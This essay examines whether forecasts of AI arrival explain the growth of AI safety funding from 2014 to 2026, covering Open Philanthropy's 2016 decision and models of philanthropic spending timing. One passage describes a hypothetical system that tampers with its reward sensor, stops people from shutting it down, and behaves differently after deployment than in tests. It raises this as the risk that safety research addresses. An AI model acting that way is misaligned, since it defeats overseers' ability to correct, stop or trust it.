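# Did AI Timeline Forecasts Drive AI Safety Funding? Field-Building Ahead of Capabilities, 2014–2026

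## The claim that safety funding was built ahead of AI progress

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that tries to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, find this definition simple and appealing, but in tension with how researchers and organisations in the field talk about their work. The donors in this history have mostly focused on the worst cases, such as people using AI to design a pathogen or AI agents escaping human control. They fund technical research on testing and controlling models, policy work, and training for people who might do either.

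Some histories of the field hold that these donors, and the organisers they paid, deliberately grew AI safety before AI was dangerous because they forecast that powerful AI might come soon. The largest funder, Open Philanthropy, describes its own past similarly. Its leaders, Berger and Oehlsen, recall in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that it began this work in 2015, two years before researchers introduced the transformer (the design behind modern language models) and seven years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In 2016 it put the chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years at 10% or more. This was its own term, which co-founder Holden Karnofsky (2016) roughly defined in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* as AI that brings on a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024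 and Plans for 2025* calls that early forecast and the accompanying investments "very prescient in hindsight".

Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in 2025, committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. These sums complicate the claim that safety funding was built ahead of AI progress, because a funder can enter a field early and still spend most of its money late. Whether forecasts explain the early entry is a separate question from whether they explain the later growth, and the answers may well differ.

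### Who pays

Coefficient Giving grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Most of its money still comes from them, though its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that it directed over $200 million from other donors that year. Open Philanthropy's programme page, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, puts its AI grants at "$370+ million", well short of the $519 million in commitments for 2024 and 2025 combined. The page's figure may predate the later commitments, or the two counts may cover different grants. The public grants database also omits most of the money from donors other than Good Ventures.

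The other philanthropic funders are much smaller. The Survival and Flourishing Fund began in 2019 with money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and uses part-time recommenders to choose its grants. It allocated $34.33 million in 2025, about $29 million of it to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). The Long-Term Future Fund started in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes evidence-led giving. It makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) puts its historical grantmaking at around $6 million a year.

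The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange and closed when the exchange collapsed that November. The academic study *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* credits the fund's grants with strengthening the AI safety community and spreading its ideas about AI. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* describes the "sizable funding gap" the fund left.

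AI laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also fund their own safety teams, in amounts that outsiders can only estimate. Governments were late to fund safety work. Britain announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, and the US National Science Foundation planned $20 million of safety grants over 2023 and 2024, of which Open Philanthropy supplied a quarter.

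### Timelines and field-building

Coefficient Giving's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* describes "by when?" as the natural response to the idea that AI will transform the world. A *timeline* is a person's or group's answer, given as a probability distribution over the year in which a stated kind of advanced AI arrives. The *median year* is the year by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance that it has arrived.

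The 2016 figure, 10% within 20 years, is one point on a probability distribution and doesn't fix the median, which could be 2045 or 2100. Karnofsky wrote in a companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that advanced AI was "quite plausibly more than 100 years away". Berger and Oehlsen report that users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the median date for artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual work) at June 2033. Comparing that date with "10% by 2036" doesn't show that timelines shortened by three years, because the forecasters, the kind of AI and the probability all differ.

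An organisation does not have a timeline in quite the way a person does. Coefficient Giving says it has no "institutional view" on AI and that its programme staff often disagree. So "the funder's forecast" is shorthand for the forecast of whoever decided a particular budget, and it can take some research to find out who that was.

A *forecast update* is any change in a stated timeline between two dates, whatever the cause. The cause might be a new argument, a conversation or a *capability milestone*. A capability milestone is a dated AI result or release that observers treated as notable, such as the release of ChatGPT or the 2016 win by DeepMind's AlphaGo program over the Go champion Lee Sedol.

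*Field-building* is spending meant to increase the number of people and institutions able to work on a problem, apart from any research it buys directly. For example, a funder might pay for a course that teaches twenty students to prove theorems about learning systems, rather than pay a mathematician to prove one. Many grants do some of each. Karnofsky argued in 2016 that having more people think about AI risk could matter later even if their early work turned out to be inessential. Daniel Dewey, who worked on Open Philanthropy's AI grants, was more guarded, saying in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* that growing the field might not be the right strategy but at least gave funders something to measure.

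### Four chains of causes

On the *anticipation account*, funding starts with a forecast. A funder sees a real chance that powerful AI will arrive early, believes that a field takes years to grow, and pays for people before any system requires them. Berger and Oehlsen tell this kind of history.

On the *forecast-update account*, an AI result shortens somebody's timeline, and the shorter timeline changes the spending. For example, the head of AI safety grantmaking at Coefficient Giving wrote in 2026 that their own timelines had shortened "largely in response to" fast progress in capabilities, the rise of AI agents that write code, revenue growth at the AI companies and daily use of the tools. A changed forecast can also change what a funder pays for. In *AI Safety Is Extremely Bottlenecked on Grantmakers*, the organisation's staff write that as their timelines shorten, they put more effort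 into filling gaps for which they have received no good application, which takes far more staff time per dollar.

On the *direct-response account*, AI progress raises safety funding even if nobody's median timeline forecast changes. A milestone alarms the public, students change their plans, legislators want advice, and funders find more proposals worth paying for. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) reports effects of this sort, with AI progress bringing more qualified researchers into safety and raising the political appetite for advocacy. It also reports that progress gave researchers better tools, an effect that involves neither attention nor forecasts but is closest to this account. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* observes that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders of 2026 have been around for a long time, and that the prominence of AI has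 not yet brought in much money from new donors. If attention raised spending, it did so mostly through people who were already giving.

The *donor-wealth account* attributes changes in safety funding to a cause outside the field, the wealth of its donors. A handful of people supply most of the money, so a change in a share price can affect the field's total funding. Open Philanthropy wrote that its available assets in the early 2020s "fell by half and then recovered half their losses", which would leave them at three-quarters of their starting value.

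The accounts differ on the timing of funding and on the reasons we would expect funders to give. They also differ on what should happen to funding when forecasts change without an AI milestone, or when a milestone doesn't change forecasts, so such cases would help test them.

| Account | Order in time | Reasons to expect from funders | Forecast moves, no milestone | Milestone, no forecast change |
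|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipation | Spending rises before the capabilities that call for the work | A chance of early arrival; the years it takes to train people | Spending follows the forecast | Spending keeps to its plan |
| Forecast-update | Milestone, then new forecast, then spending | A named result that shortened timelines | Spending follows, but no milestone can take the credit | Spending stays where it was |
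| Direct-response | Milestone, then spending; forecasts may change later or never | Better applicants, public concern, openings in policy | No effect | Spending rises |
| Donor-wealth | Asset prices or new donors, then spending, often across a donor's other causes too | The size of the budget; a higher or lower bar for grants | No effect | No effect, unless the milestone enriches donors |

The anticipation and forecast-update accounts have the same entries in the last two columns because both place a forecast immediately before the funding. They differ on where the forecast came from, but can overlap even there. Berger and Oehlsen say that the 2016 estimate rested "in part on the rate of progress at the time". The grants that followed came before ChatGPT but after several years of striking results from neural networks, so they plausibly fit both accounts.

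The exception in the bottom right corner of the table matters more than it used to, because the OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI. A model release that raises the company's value also raises the amount the foundation could give away, so a milestone can increase safety funding by making a funder wealthier.

All four accounts can be partly true. A donor's spending on AI safety is the donor's total giving multiplied by the share that goes to AI safety. Wealth mostly affects the total, forecasts mostly affect the share, and the supply of good people and proposals limits how much a funder can usefully spend. In 2025, Coefficient Giving's AI commitments grew by a factor of about 2.1 while its total giving grew by "over 50%", so the share going to AI must have risen by a little under 40%. The larger part of the growth seems to have come from the increase in total giving, but that total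 includes the AI grants. If the total was around $1 billion, the figure *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* repeats, the extra $183 million for AI made up about half of the whole increase. A donor who had become convinced that AI was urgent might have increased total giving for that reason.

Coefficient Giving's explanation for 2026 cites both shorter timelines and a possible wave of new philanthropic money. It wants organisations to be large enough to use that money if it comes, so it is preparing for new donors as well as for AI progress.

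### An invented case

Suppose a foundation gives $10 million to AI safety in 2017 and $25 million in 2019. In March 2018, a laboratory presents a system that surprises specialists. That September, the foundation's main adviser circulates a memo in which she moves her median year for transformative AI from 2060 to 2045. Between 2017 and 2019, the donor's shares also more than double in value, and grant applications rise from 40 to 110.

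Several explanations fit the growth in funding. The staff may have planned from the start to grow at this pace, based on a forecast they made years earlier. The March result may have persuaded the adviser, who then persuaded the board. The board may instead have never opened her memo and funded more because it had more good applications. Or the donor may give AI safety 5% of his total giving, and he had more to give.

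Further facts would help distinguish these explanations. A 2016 budget that tentatively set aside $25 million for 2019 would favour anticipation and make the 2018 result look irrelevant. If there was no such budget and the foundation's total giving rose from $200 million to $500 million, AI safety received 5% in both years, and the increase can be explained without any forecast. If total giving stayed at $200 million, AI safety's portion rose from 5% to 12.5%, and the donor's shareholdings explain very little of the increase.

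That would leave the adviser and the applications. Board minutes citing her memo would support the forecast explanation, as would grants that make sense mainly if AI arrives by 2045. But if a draft of the memo dated January 2018 already has the new median year, the March result cannot have caused the change, and the forecast-update account loses its first step, from the result to the forecast. If another foundation doubled its grants after the March result even though its advisers had not changed their forecasts, that would be good evidence for direct response. With enough dated forecasts and budgets, one could try to estimate how much of a milestone's effect on funding comes through changed forecasts, but a single funder supplies few data points.

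FTX, a large funder of AI safety, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the best-known milestone in AI progress, on 30 November. Both events affected funding totals for 2023, and their effects are hard to separate.

### How far to trust the reasons funders give

A funder's explanation can be sincere and complete, sincere but incomplete, or a tidy story written once the outcome was clear. The date of the document helps to tell these apart. Karnofsky published his reasons in May 2016, when he could not know how the forecast would turn out. He wrote that if the chance of transformative AI within 20 years were negligible, he would still have made the cause a focus area, but would not have ranked it so high. That is unusually good evidence because it shows how much the forecast affected his ranking. The verdict "very prescient in hindsight" dates from 2025. It is probably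 sincere, but funders whose early bets look foolish have less reason to write such sentences, so this kind of praise is better evidence of the outcome than of the motive.

Coefficient Giving wrote its 2025 appeal for prospective donors, who would naturally like to hear that it took up AI safety "long before it was widely recognized as a global priority". In the same appeal, it admits that it had been slow to act on its view that advances in AI were raising the returns to technical safety work, and that it was now trying to catch up. I would put more weight on the admission, since it did not help the appeal.

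Some reasons for grants may never have been written down. A commenter on Eliezer Yudkowsky's December 2025 post, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, recalled a private talk in 2018 by people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy on AI. The speakers wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality because they feared others would conclude that AI was important to get into but not that it was dangerous. This is weak evidence, since it rests on one person's memory of a closed meeting seven years earlier. If the account is right, though, public grant documents from those years understate the role of forecasts, and timelines may have influenced a grant even if its write-up never mentions them.

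## Why an expected arrival date should change spending today

A forecast can explain a grant only if the arrival date gives the donor some reason to act differently, and it isn't obvious that it does. A donor who fears a catastrophe from AI in 2045 could pay researchers now. She could also invest the money and pay many more of them in 2040, when they will know what kind of system they have to make safe. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), compared these options a year before Open Philanthropy began its work on AI. (Existential risks are threats of human extinction or of some equally permanent disaster.)

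### Waiting and starting early

Ord's main reason for waiting is "nearsightedness". He imagines someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may find that another risk mattered more, that she chose the wrong part of AI, that regulation would have done more good, or that mainstream AI researchers would have solved her problem anyway. Later researchers will also have better tools. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

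Other kinds of early work suffer much less from this. Money, political influence and people who care about the problem can all move to whichever risk turns out to matter, and some of them compound. Ord guessed that an hour of movement building could produce a hundred hours of later work. That guess is more plausible the more years remain. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note from a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, puts the past growth of the effective altruism community at 10% to 25% a year. Many AI safety donors come from that community. An hour of recruiting would take about 21 years to become a hundred hours at 25% annual growth, and 48 years at 10%. After five years, it would become 3.1 hours at the higher rate and 1.6 at the lower. Ord added that growth levels off once a movement has reached the people most easily interested,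 and that growing too fast can change a movement's values or increase its risk of collapse.

Ord gave three more reasons to start early. A movement heading in the wrong direction gains more if it finds out sooner. A degree or a better-run organisation is useful for longer if it comes first. And some research has to be done in stages, each building on the one before, so hiring ten times as many people in the final year can't replace ten years of work. Ord was least sure of the third reason, because the business examples he knew of suggested a lead time of a couple of years at most.

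Ord then cited a survey of 174 experts by the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group. Their median estimate gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. Among leading AI researchers, the figure was 2050. He concluded that most of the risk lay 25 to 35 years away, which was long enough for nearsightedness to spoil a lot of specific research and for growth to bring large gains.

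In Ord's argument, a long wait makes field-building attractive. A funder who paid for courses and fellowships in 2015 may have thought AI was near, but one who expected it in 2045 had good reason to make the same grants. Early field-building grants are therefore weak evidence for the anticipation account unless the funder also said when it expected AI to arrive.

Research grants are also hard to classify, because a grant for a mathematical paper can be meant to build the field. Ord accepted that some early research is worth paying for because it shows whether a risk is credible, earns the subject academic respect, or gives a young movement something concrete to show people.

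### Weighting each arrival date by what a dollar can do

Ord's argument leaves out the chance that AI arrives well before the median year. Many people will be able to work on AI that arrives in 2060, but only people already active can do anything about AI that arrives in ten years. If each extra researcher adds less than the one before, a dollar does more good if AI arrives early, because less other money will have been spent by then.

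Suppose a funder gives a 10% chance to early arrival and a 50% chance to late arrival, with the other 40% on still later dates or never. The median year falls in the late period. A dollar does 1 unit of good if AI arrives early but only 0.1 units if it arrives late, because governments and companies will have spent heavily by then. The early case adds 0.10 × 1 = 0.10 to the dollar's expected value, and the late case adds 0.50 × 0.1 = 0.05. The early case contributes twice as much even though the funder considers it one-fifth as likely, so a funder with a late median can sensibly plan for early arrival.

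The example also shows why the median arrival year can be a poor guide to spending. If new evidence moves the funder's median from 2075 to 2060 but leaves the chance of early arrival at 10%, the expected value of a dollar stays the same. If the evidence moves five percentage points from late arrival to early arrival, that value rises by 30%, from 0.15 to 0.195, though the median may barely move. Karnofsky's 2016 estimate was of the chance of arrival within 20 years, which is the kind of figure used in this calculation.

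All of this depends on the ten-to-one ratio between what a dollar does early and late. If a dollar did 0.2 units of good in the late case, the two cases would tie. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, tried to put numbers on the ratio. He compared an AI-soon problem S, where people first face human-level AI within 20 years, with an AI-later problem L, where they face it 20 to 70 years out. Nobody knew how hard either problem was, so he assumed that the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the resources spent on it. An extra unit of work is then worth less in proportion to the total that the problem will ever receive. This gives the value of extra work on S relative to L:

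v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here p is the probability of facing the problem, n is how relevant today's work on it will be, and r is the total work it will receive before somebody needs the answer. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3, so extra work on the problem that might arrive soon looked about three times as valuable.

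That calculation assumes that work today has no effect on how much work others do later. Cotton-Barratt's other model assumes that each field grows exponentially and that a 1% boost today leaves it 1% larger permanently. The relevance and total-resource terms then drop out, leaving the ratio of probabilities times the ratio of work already done on the two problems. The medians give 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on the later problem is about 1.5 times as valuable. He thought the truth lay somewhere between the two models.

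The inputs are very rough. Eight people estimated the ratio of probabilities, and five estimated each of the others. Their answers for the resource ratio ran from 1.4 to 30, and that range alone could move the 3.3 anywhere from about 0.5 to 10. Cotton-Barratt drew only a weak conclusion, that the field should probably pay more attention to early arrival. He also suspected that people avoid such work because they hate to look silly, since someone who works on early arrival and correctly gives it a 1% chance will seem to have wasted their time 99 times out of 100. He thanks Daniel Dewey for conversations, so at least one of Open Philanthropy's AI grantmakers knew the argument, although this doesn't show that it changed a grant.

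For very large donors, the ratio may be reversed. Forethought agrees that very early arrival is neglected, but a fund with tens of billions of dollars would struggle to spend the money well by 2027, because new projects take time to grow and new researchers take time to train. In the example above, the first million dollars might do 1 unit of good per dollar in the early case, and the ten-billionth dollar almost none. Forethought tentatively advises experienced people who can start work at once to concentrate on early arrival, and funders who want to prevent an AI takeover to concentrate on dates nearer 2035.

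The note also considers how good the future would be if people avoided an AI takeover, which the simple calculation omits. Its two contributors put that value 29% and 54% higher if AI research becomes fully automated by 2035 rather than by 2027, mostly because they expect a slower transition to make extreme concentrations of power less likely. They admit that if they guessed again on a different day, the order could reverse.

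### How fast to spend

A donor can use leverage to choose which arrival dates to plan for, but not to decide how much of a fortune to spend each year. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) uses a numerical model to work out annual spending. In the model, one funder controls all the money committed to AI risk, starting with $4 billion, and each year spends some on research and some on influence over the people who build AI. Unspent money grows at 20% a year at first and eventually at 8.5%. Doubling a year's research budget makes the stock of research grow only 1.23 times as fast. Influence fades with a half-life of 2.8 years and gets more expensive as other groups compete for it.

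In the model, the chance that things go well when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives depends on the research and influence built up by then. That chance rises along an S-shaped curve, so spending achieves little at first, then a lot, then little again. For each possible year, the model multiplies the probability that AGI arrives in that year by the chance of success if it does, and discounts the result by 2% a year. The best spending schedule has the highest total across all years. The table gives the average share of capital that the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030.

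| Difficulty (chance of success if AGI arrived at once) | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (25%) | about 25% | about 18% | about 15% |
| Medium (10%) | about 30% | about 12% | about 10% |
| Hard (4%) | about 35% | about 8% | about 5% to 6.5% |

Cook and Corlouer put actual spending at 3% a year at most, lower than every rate in the table. The forecast matters most when safety is hard. In that case, moving the median from 2050 to 2030 raises the best spending rate at least fivefold, because a funder with little time has to spend now to have any chance of climbing the curve, while one with decades to go can save until she can afford to reach the steep part.

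A larger fortune has a similar effect. With ten times the starting money, the best schedule spends a much higher percentage each year, because the donor can already reach the steep part of the curve. A donor whose shares have risen sharply may have good reason to spend faster even if her forecast hasn't changed, which makes it harder to tell whether donors' wealth or updated forecasts drove funding.

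Cook and Corlouer derived their starting sum from a total of $32.3 billion held by donors in the effective altruism community, of which $17 billion was Sam Bankman-Fried's. They published on 24 October 2022, 18 days before FTX's bankruptcy. Their model assumes that capital grows smoothly, so it does not account for a sudden loss of donor wealth like this one.

There are other reasons not to rely on the exact percentages. The model has around 40 inputs, and Cook says he spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more". It also leaves out research that others would fund, which he and Corlouer call its biggest weakness. The economist Philip Trammell found a fault in how it handles a "fire alarm", a final period when funders know AGI is close. Cook agreed and said he had not recomputed those results, although the figures in the table assume no fire alarm. That November he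 reran the model with ranges instead of single guesses for nearly all the inputs. The best constant rate was 4% to 6% a year, still above what donors were spending but far below 35%.

A simpler model produces lower rates. In *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, donors decide once a decade how much to spend, and money left over after AGI still has some value. The best spending rate peaks at 3% a year if the median arrival date for AGI is 2050, and at 5% if it is ten years away. If the median is a century away, donors should spend nothing for 50 years. In an earlier version, leftover money had no value and donors spent far more each decade. The best rate therefore depends heavily on whether money will be useful after AGI, but in both versions a shorter timeline means faster spending.

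Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, imagined a funder who is unsure whether the right median arrival date is 2027 or 2039. Going from near certainty in 2039 to near certainty in 2027, and changing the spending plan to match, raises the discounted chance of success by about 40%. The opposite move raises it by about 20%. Shifting less than ten percentage points of credence between the two medians makes almost no difference. On this model, a sensible funder wouldn't change the budget after every impressive AI result, so a flat budget after a minor update is only weak evidence against the forecast-update account.

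Cook also thought that donors were spending too little even for someone who expected AGI around 2039. If he was right, something other than long timelines was holding spending down. An outsider commenting on the simpler model guessed that Open Philanthropy based its savings rate on whether it could find good projects rather than on its timelines.

### What a shorter forecast does to the mix of grants

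An updated forecast can also change what a funder buys without changing the total it spends. Suppose a foundation spends $10 million a year on fellowships, whose students need about six years to become independent researchers, and on grants to working researchers. If AI arrives within ten years, each $1 million of fellowships does 0.2 units of good and each $1 million of grants does 1.5. If AI arrives later, the same amount of fellowships does 3 units, because the students have had time to train others, and the same amount of grants does 1, because some of the research addressed the wrong problem.

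With a 20% chance of arrival within ten years, $1 million of fellowships is worth 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.44 units, against 1.1 for research grants. If the chance rises to 70%, fellowships fall to 1.04 and research grants rise to 1.35. Research grants become the better choice above about 61%. Because each programme would have diminishing returns, the foundation probably wouldn't fund only one, but it might move from $7 million of fellowships and $3 million of research grants to the reverse. The yearly total would still be $10 million, so anyone who looked only at that figure might conclude that the forecast had no effect.

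Cook and Corlouer found a similar pattern in an alternative version of their model, where a community can either build capacity, such as skills, people and trust, or use it up on work that helps immediately but soon becomes outdated. With a median arrival date of 2030, the community should use up 5% to 10% of its capacity each year. With a median of 2040 or 2050, it should use up at most about 3%.

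According to Forethought, outreach to school and university students and support for junior politicians who might one day hold important offices both lose much of their value if AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027. Detailed plans that rely on existing safety techniques become more valuable in that case. Funding based on a mistaken forecast of early arrival needn't be entirely wasted, since the researchers can move on to other problems.

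This effect is hard to find in grant records for two reasons. "Field-building" covers both a three-month course for experienced engineers and a scholarship for an eighteen-year-old, and a shorter timeline mainly weakens the case for the scholarship. The mix of grants should also change as time passes, even if forecasts stay the same. Ord expected the best career advice to shift over the decades from movement building towards specialist technical work. A funder who has always expected AI in 2045 has 30 years left in 2015 and ten in 2035, so should favour quicker projects by 2035.

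### The case for patience

Trammell has made the best-known case for holding money back. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, starts from a spender who has a fixed budget, earns a constant return r on what she saves, and discounts later benefits at a rate δ. The best share of the remaining budget to spend each year is

α = (rγ − r + δ)/γ

where γ measures how quickly extra spending loses value. When γ is 1, which corresponds to logarithmic returns, the formula reduces to α = δ. Someone who discounts the future by 0.5% a year should then spend 0.5% of her money each year, whatever her investments earn. With a 5% return, her fortune keeps growing.

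Trammell's main result concerns two funders of the same cause who differ in patience. In the simplest settings, the less patient funder pays for everything up to some date and the more patient one pays for everything after it. A patient donor who sees others spending quickly therefore has a reason to spend nothing for a long time. Patience varies a good deal. In a survey Trammell cites of people in the effective altruism community, 44% of respondents reported no preference for earlier benefits as such, while 10% discounted later ones by 5% a year or more.

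AI timelines can give even a patient donor a reason to spend sooner. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that AI arrives and makes her money useless, which implies a median of about 14 years. This chance acts like an addition to δ, the rate at which she discounts future years, so with logarithmic returns she should spend about 5% of her money annually even if she values all years equally. If the yearly chance is 2%, for a median of about 35 years, she should spend about 2%. The formula fits AI safety only loosely because it assumes that spending produces benefits in the same year, whereas most safety work produces them when advanced AI arrives.

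"Patient" can also mean different things in these arguments. *Being specific about empirical beliefs that push for more patience* proposes using the word for the view that a community is spending too quickly. By that definition, Cook and Corlouer are impatient, even though most of their schedules leave over 80% of the money invested each year.

The 80,000 Hours interview *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’* raises the objections that humanity might destroy itself before a patient fund spends anything, and that future people might be too rich to need its help. Advanced AI could bring about either outcome. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* favours waiting in general but concedes that there is no simple model or evidence for how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time.

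In 2026 the argument for waiting returned in a form that depends on short timelines. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson argue that philanthropists who take transformative AI seriously should expect investment returns of perhaps 10 to 100 times. They think donors should spend most of their money during the "intelligence explosion", a period of very fast progress once AI systems do the work of AI researchers, rather than treat AGI as a deadline for spending.

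Manifund, a grantmaking platform, replies in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* that charitable money will grow faster still, because future donors who expect powerful AI already own shares in AI companies. If a donor's $1 billion grows tenfold while everyone else's giving grows twentyfold, her share of the total shrinks. MacAskill estimated in a draft that a large donor might give away 5% of her current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund thinks 30% to 50% would be better, so people who all take early arrival seriously can differ by a factor of six to ten on how much to spend before it.

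## Open Philanthropy's decision to prioritise AI risk in 2016

Ord had described a choice between waiting and starting early, and in 2016 Open Philanthropy chose to start early. Karnofsky explained why in two posts dated 6 May. He argued in the first that transformative AI might arrive within 20 years, and in the second that a philanthropist could do something useful about it now. The posts show how much the decision relied on a forecast, and the forecast on what AI systems had recently done.

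### The argument, premise by premise

Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more. He called this figure moderately robust, meaning he was fairly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would also arrive at 10% or more. He called a figure of 1% or more highly robust, meaning he was highly confident that such an investigation would arrive at no less than 1%.

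He also said that AI would count as transformative if it could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then changed the world as much as the industrial revolution did. It would also count if it could do the work behind most full-time jobs in 2016, or over half of the world's wages, at about the cost of employing people. Surveillance or weapons built around AI would qualify if they drove a change that large. Readers tended to imagine a smaller change. A later note by Luke Muehlhauser, *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, showed the intended size by charting six measures of human welfare and power across recorded history. The change after the industrial revolution was much larger than the changes from the Black Death or the two world wars.

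The horizon was 20 years because Karnofsky thought foundations had often waited a very long time for results, especially when they were helping a field or an institution to grow. A technology that might be 20 years away was therefore already "urgent" for a funder. He worried about people misusing very powerful AI and about accidents in which a capable system pursues a badly specified goal. He thought the stakes were so much higher than those of any US policy cause he had considered that even a 10% chance of such AI within 20 years was enough to make it a priority.

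The cause also looked neglected. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that does mathematical research on making smarter-than-human AI safe, had a budget of about $1 million a year, as did the Future of Humanity Institute. Elon Musk had given $10 million for safety research in 2015 but was now putting his time and much of his funding into OpenAI. Karnofsky knew of no other private funder of that size.

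Karnofsky's main doubt for years had been whether anyone could do useful work so early. He had given weight to an argument much like Ord's "nearsightedness", that AI methods would change so much before transformative AI arrived that early technical work would be irrelevant. He said he changed his mind partly because of the forecast itself, since the objection is weaker if transformative AI may arrive within 20 years. A series of conversations about specific technical problems also convinced him that there was plenty worth doing however long transformative AI took.

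One of those problems concerns reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. A program playing an Atari game can raise its score only by playing well. A more capable system in the wider world might find that it can get more reward by tampering with the sensor that reports it, and by stopping people from switching the system off or repairing the sensor. It might pass every test and behave this way only after deployment. Researchers could already look for designs that avoid this problem.

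The forecast therefore supports the claims that the problem is important and that early work is useful. The last premise, that a larger field is worth having even if its first research proves useless, hardly depends on the forecast and would be about as true if AI arrived in 2060.

In the second post, Karnofsky said firmly that he would have made AI risk a focus area even without the forecast, but would have ranked it lower. In the first, he wrote only that the cause "would probably still be a focus area". Nobody can check this hypothetical directly, but his earlier writing on AI, described below, gives it some support.

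### Staff time before money

A week before the two posts, Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016* had set out what AI's high rank would mean for staff and grants. Dewey would work on AI full-time, and Karnofsky and Nick Beckstead, who normally worked across causes, would also give it significant time. Biosecurity, criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare each had a target of at least $10 million in grants, but AI had none, and Karnofsky warned that it might not receive much money that year.

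He still described AI as the biggest bet of 2016, because senior staff time was scarcer than money. He saw few grants ready to make and hoped a year of work would turn up more. This focus left less time for choosing other causes and improving the organisation's cost-effectiveness estimates. He also set no goal for scientific research that year, partly because the senior generalists were busy with AI. He planned to review the arrangement after about a year.

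Open Philanthropy's 2016 grant target for AI was lower than its target for farm animal welfare, although AI had a larger claim on its leader's time. Testing the role of forecasts by comparing them with annual spending would miss this priority, or detect it only in later years, when the staff's work led to grants.

Karnofsky also had a reason to move quickly that did not involve AI timelines. He expected more philanthropists to adopt a similar approach in future, which would reduce the difference Open Philanthropy's money made. He applied this reasoning to all of the organisation's most promising causes.

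### Where the 10% came from

Karnofsky said he gave much more weight to his conversations with technical advisers than to expert surveys or trends in computing. He discussed the surveys and trends first because many readers would expect a forecast like this to come from them.

The survey Karnofsky found most useful was by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, who reported in 2014 the answers of researchers drawn from the 100 most-cited living AI scientists. Müller and Bostrom asked about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Karnofsky considered this mostly stricter than transformative AI, since a system that could only do science might transform the world without being able to do most jobs.

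| Chance that high-level machine intelligence exists | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2024 | 2034 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2072 |
| 90% | 2070 | 2168 |

Both of the 10% dates fall before 2036, so the survey results were consistent with his view. He suspected, though, that most respondents had answered without much thought. The dates may be too early if enthusiasts were more likely to take part, or too late if respondents projected past progress forward without allowing for the growth in researchers and funding.

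Muehlhauser, who had run MIRI before joining Open Philanthropy as a research analyst, reviewed the wider evidence on AI timelines for the organisation in 2016. He also noted that the median of published forecasts seemed to have moved about one year later with each year that passed. People who have no idea when a technology will arrive may say 10 to 50 years, because anything sooner seems rash and anything later seems overconfident. If the AI scientists did this, their agreement with Karnofsky is only weak evidence that he was right.

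The computing trends were no more useful. Forecasters estimate how much computation a human brain does, then work out when a machine with that capacity will be affordable. Muehlhauser collected several results. One method, associated with the roboticist Hans Moravec, implied that brain-equivalent computing was already available for about $3 an hour. Another gave dates between 2027 and 2055, and a third between 2042 and 2087. The underlying estimates of the brain's computation differed by many orders of magnitude, and most AI scientists he had spoken to expected software to be the bottleneck. The trends roughly matched the expert surveys, but experts had known about projections like Moravec's for years and may have based their answers on them.

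Muehlhauser concluded that "very little" was known. His own 70% confidence interval for high-level machine intelligence ran from 10 to 120 years, and he called even that unstable. That range is compatible with Karnofsky's figure but does little to support it. Spreading the 70% evenly over those 110 years gives the decade from 2026 to 2036 about 6%, or about 20% if it is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, which favours the early years.

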